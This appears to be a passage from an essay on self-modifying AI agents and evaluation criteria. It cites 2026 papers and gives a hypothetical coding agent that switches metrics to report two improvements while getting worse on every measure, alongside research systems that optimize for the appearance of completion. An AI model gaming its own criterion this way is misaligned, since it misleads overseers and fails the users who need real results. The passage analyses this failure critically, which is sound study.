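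No outside score guided the GPT search, and from the sixth generation on, most of its changes concerned tools for reading the agents' own editing records. The final agents did not use the main record-reading tool on any of the 269 benchmark tasks. The tool may have made self-editing easier, but a search that rewarded benchmark results would have been less likely to keep refining it.

### The argument that a freely changed criterion measures nothing

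In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue that a change is an improvement only relative to some criterion, and that the criterion must stay meaningful as the system changes. If the same family of models proposes the change, sets the target and judges the result, a rising score may only mean that the models agree with each other more. Freedom to rewrite the criterion would then not be worth having, because the system could no longer distinguish real improvement from apparent improvement.

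Suppose the coding agent can switch to a new measure whenever it likes. These are its results on 50 bugs:

| Version | Bugs fixed | Right files found | Clear descriptions written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 30 | 25 |
| 2 | 20 | 38 | 20 |
| 3 | 18 | 28 | 24 |

After writing version 2, the agent switches from counting bugs to counting files, and the score rises from 30 to 38. After writing version 3, it switches to descriptions, and the score rises from 20 to 24. Both comparisons are accurate, and the agent logs two improvements in a row, but version 3 is worse than version 1 on all three measures.

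*Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (2026) describes how automated research systems can drift into optimizing for whatever makes their work look complete. Because a system can check a single score internally, there is less pressure to seek outside judgment, and little reason to show the results to specialists once internal checks seem sufficient. Adding an outside checker helps only if its verdict can stop the loop.

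These objections apply to isolated systems, and a system can be free of human control without being isolated. Zenil and colleagues make this point themselves. A research agent could read instruments, run experiments and submit its conjectures to independent checkers with very little human labour. They care about whether the system keeps some channel through which its current model can be shown to be wrong.

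Another reply is that a fixed criterion may itself be the problem. Zhang and colleagues suggest that evaluators that develop with the agents could sustain progress for longer. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) distinguishes four cases: the evaluator stays fixed, people change it, the system changes it under the control of a fixed outside reference, or the system changes it without one. The argument about meaningless scores applies fully only to the last case. The RQGM has a fixed outside reference, its anchor.

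With an anchor, the standard still comes from whoever chose the anchor, so the system has gained freedom only over means. Without one, a coding agent that switches its criterion from bugs to files sets its own aim, and it seems reasonable to call that autonomy. However, this autonomy gives the people who wanted their bugs fixed no reason to expect a better agent.
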